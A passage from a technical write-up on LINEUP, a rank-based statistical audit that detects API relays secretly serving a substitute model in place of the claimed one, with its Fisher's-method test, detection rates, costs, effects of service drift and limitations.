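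A single turn provides little power. Since $L$ and $T$ cannot be negative, $u$ is never smaller than $V/(m+1)$. To reject at significance level $\alpha$, the auditor needs $u\le\alpha$, which requires $V\le(m+1)\alpha$. This condition holds with probability $\min(1,(m+1)\alpha)$. With four references and a 5% level, the auditor can therefore detect a substitute from one turn at most 25% of the time, even if the substitute's reply always ranks last. At the same level, the limit reaches 100% only with at least 19 references.

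LINEUP therefore combines $k$ turns with Fisher's method:

$$F=-2\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ln u_t.$$

For an honest relay, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom, so a four-turn audit at the 5% level rejects when $F$ exceeds 15.5. Suppose the relay's reply ranks last in all four turns and the values of $u$ are 0.12, 0.06, 0.16 and 0.10. None is below 0.05, but $F$ is 18.1, so the audit rejects. A substitute whose replies always ranked last would fail about 96% of four-turn audits.

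The auditor must draw new references at every turn because ranks against one shared reference set are correlated, as Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). If the shared references score unusually high, every honest reply looks suspicious. With a shared set and three times as many test points as references, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% level wrongly rejects 20.5% of the time in large samples.

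LINEUP resembles the rank test by Zhu and colleagues, but it does not need a local copy of the weights, so an auditor can also use it on Claude and GPT.

### Results for Sonnet and Sol

The main trial had 80 honest sessions for each claimed model and 40 substituted sessions for each of six pairings of a claimed model with a substitute. The auditor checked turns 5 to 8 of each session, with four references per turn. Tian fixed the main hypotheses before generating the data. LINEUP wrongly rejected 9 of 160 honest sessions (5.6%, 95% confidence interval 2.5% to 9.4%) and detected 81% of the substitutes (76% to 85%). The 16 reference calls for one session cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

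The table compares LINEUP with a fixed threshold on the same classifier's scores.

| Claimed model | Model that answered | Rejected by LINEUP | Rejected by the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Sonnet (honest) | 6% | 6% |
| Sonnet | Haiku | 78% | 70% |
| Sonnet | DeepSeek | 62% | 62% |
| Sonnet | MiniMax | 93% | 95% |
| Sol | Sol (honest) | 5% | 11% |
| Sol | Luna | 97% | 93% |
| Sol | DeepSeek | 97% | 97% |
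| Sol | MiniMax | 57% | 42% |

The comparison gives the fixed threshold an advantage, because Tian set it using honest sessions generated at the same time and with the same settings, and auditors rarely have such sessions. The two methods performed about equally well under those conditions, and LINEUP's apparent lead on Haiku was not statistically significant. With the weaker classifier, which is based on word and character sequences, LINEUP detected 75% of substitutes and the threshold detected 55%.

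The shared history matters more than the ranking. When Tian ran the model equality test with references that had the same history, it wrongly rejected only 8% of honest sessions but detected 58% of substitutes. A version of the test that compared the neural classifier's internal representations of the replies detected every substitute and wrongly rejected 5% of honest sessions.

The choice of score also determines which claim the audit tests. In trials with open models, the neural score rarely rejected a genuine model because of a new temperature, an added system prompt or 8-bit weights (0% to 14% of sessions), so it suits the exact-model claim. A score based on the claimed model's own token probabilities is better for testing the configuration claim, because it rejected the model every time the temperature changed.

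Partial diversion is still difficult to detect. In the open-model trials, with eight references per turn and eight audited turns, LINEUP detected diversion in 78% to 79% of sessions when a relay diverted half of the later turns, and in 35% to 36% when the relay diverted a quarter of them.

### References gathered days later

In an earlier trial, Tian collected the official answers two to four days after the replies under audit, and LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions, probably because the service had changed in the meantime. The replies and the official answers would then come from different distributions and not be exchangeable, even though the relay was honest.

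The evidence for this explanation is weak. A test with a true error rate of 5% would reject at least 3 of 24 honest sessions about 12% of the time. The earlier trial also averaged 955 reasoning tokens per reference, compared with 254 in the main trial, so the delay was not the only difference between them.

But official services do change within days. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) disclosed a bug that degraded a small share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and had a larger impact from August 29. A second bug affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from August 26 to September 5. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected likely changes at several providers, but had no ground truth to confirm them. Tian recommends collecting the references within the same minute as the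 reply, but did not measure how long they remain valid.

### Limits of the evidence

The results for closed models come from one author's study of two claimed models, both set to low reasoning effort. The dialogues were chats, but many buyers use relays for coding agents. LINEUP still worked in a pilot that gave open models a long agent-style system prompt and tool descriptions, but only 1% of replies called a tool and no tool ran.

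Most of the user messages were also simulated. With messages from real conversations, the handoff shift kept its direction in all four pairs of open models that Tian tested, but it was much smaller in two of them (4.4 instead of 8.4, and 2.4 instead of 8.1). LINEUP's error rates stayed about the same.

LINEUP also requires access to the official model, with the settings the relay is supposed to use, so buyers in regions where the developer does not sell access could not collect the references themselves.
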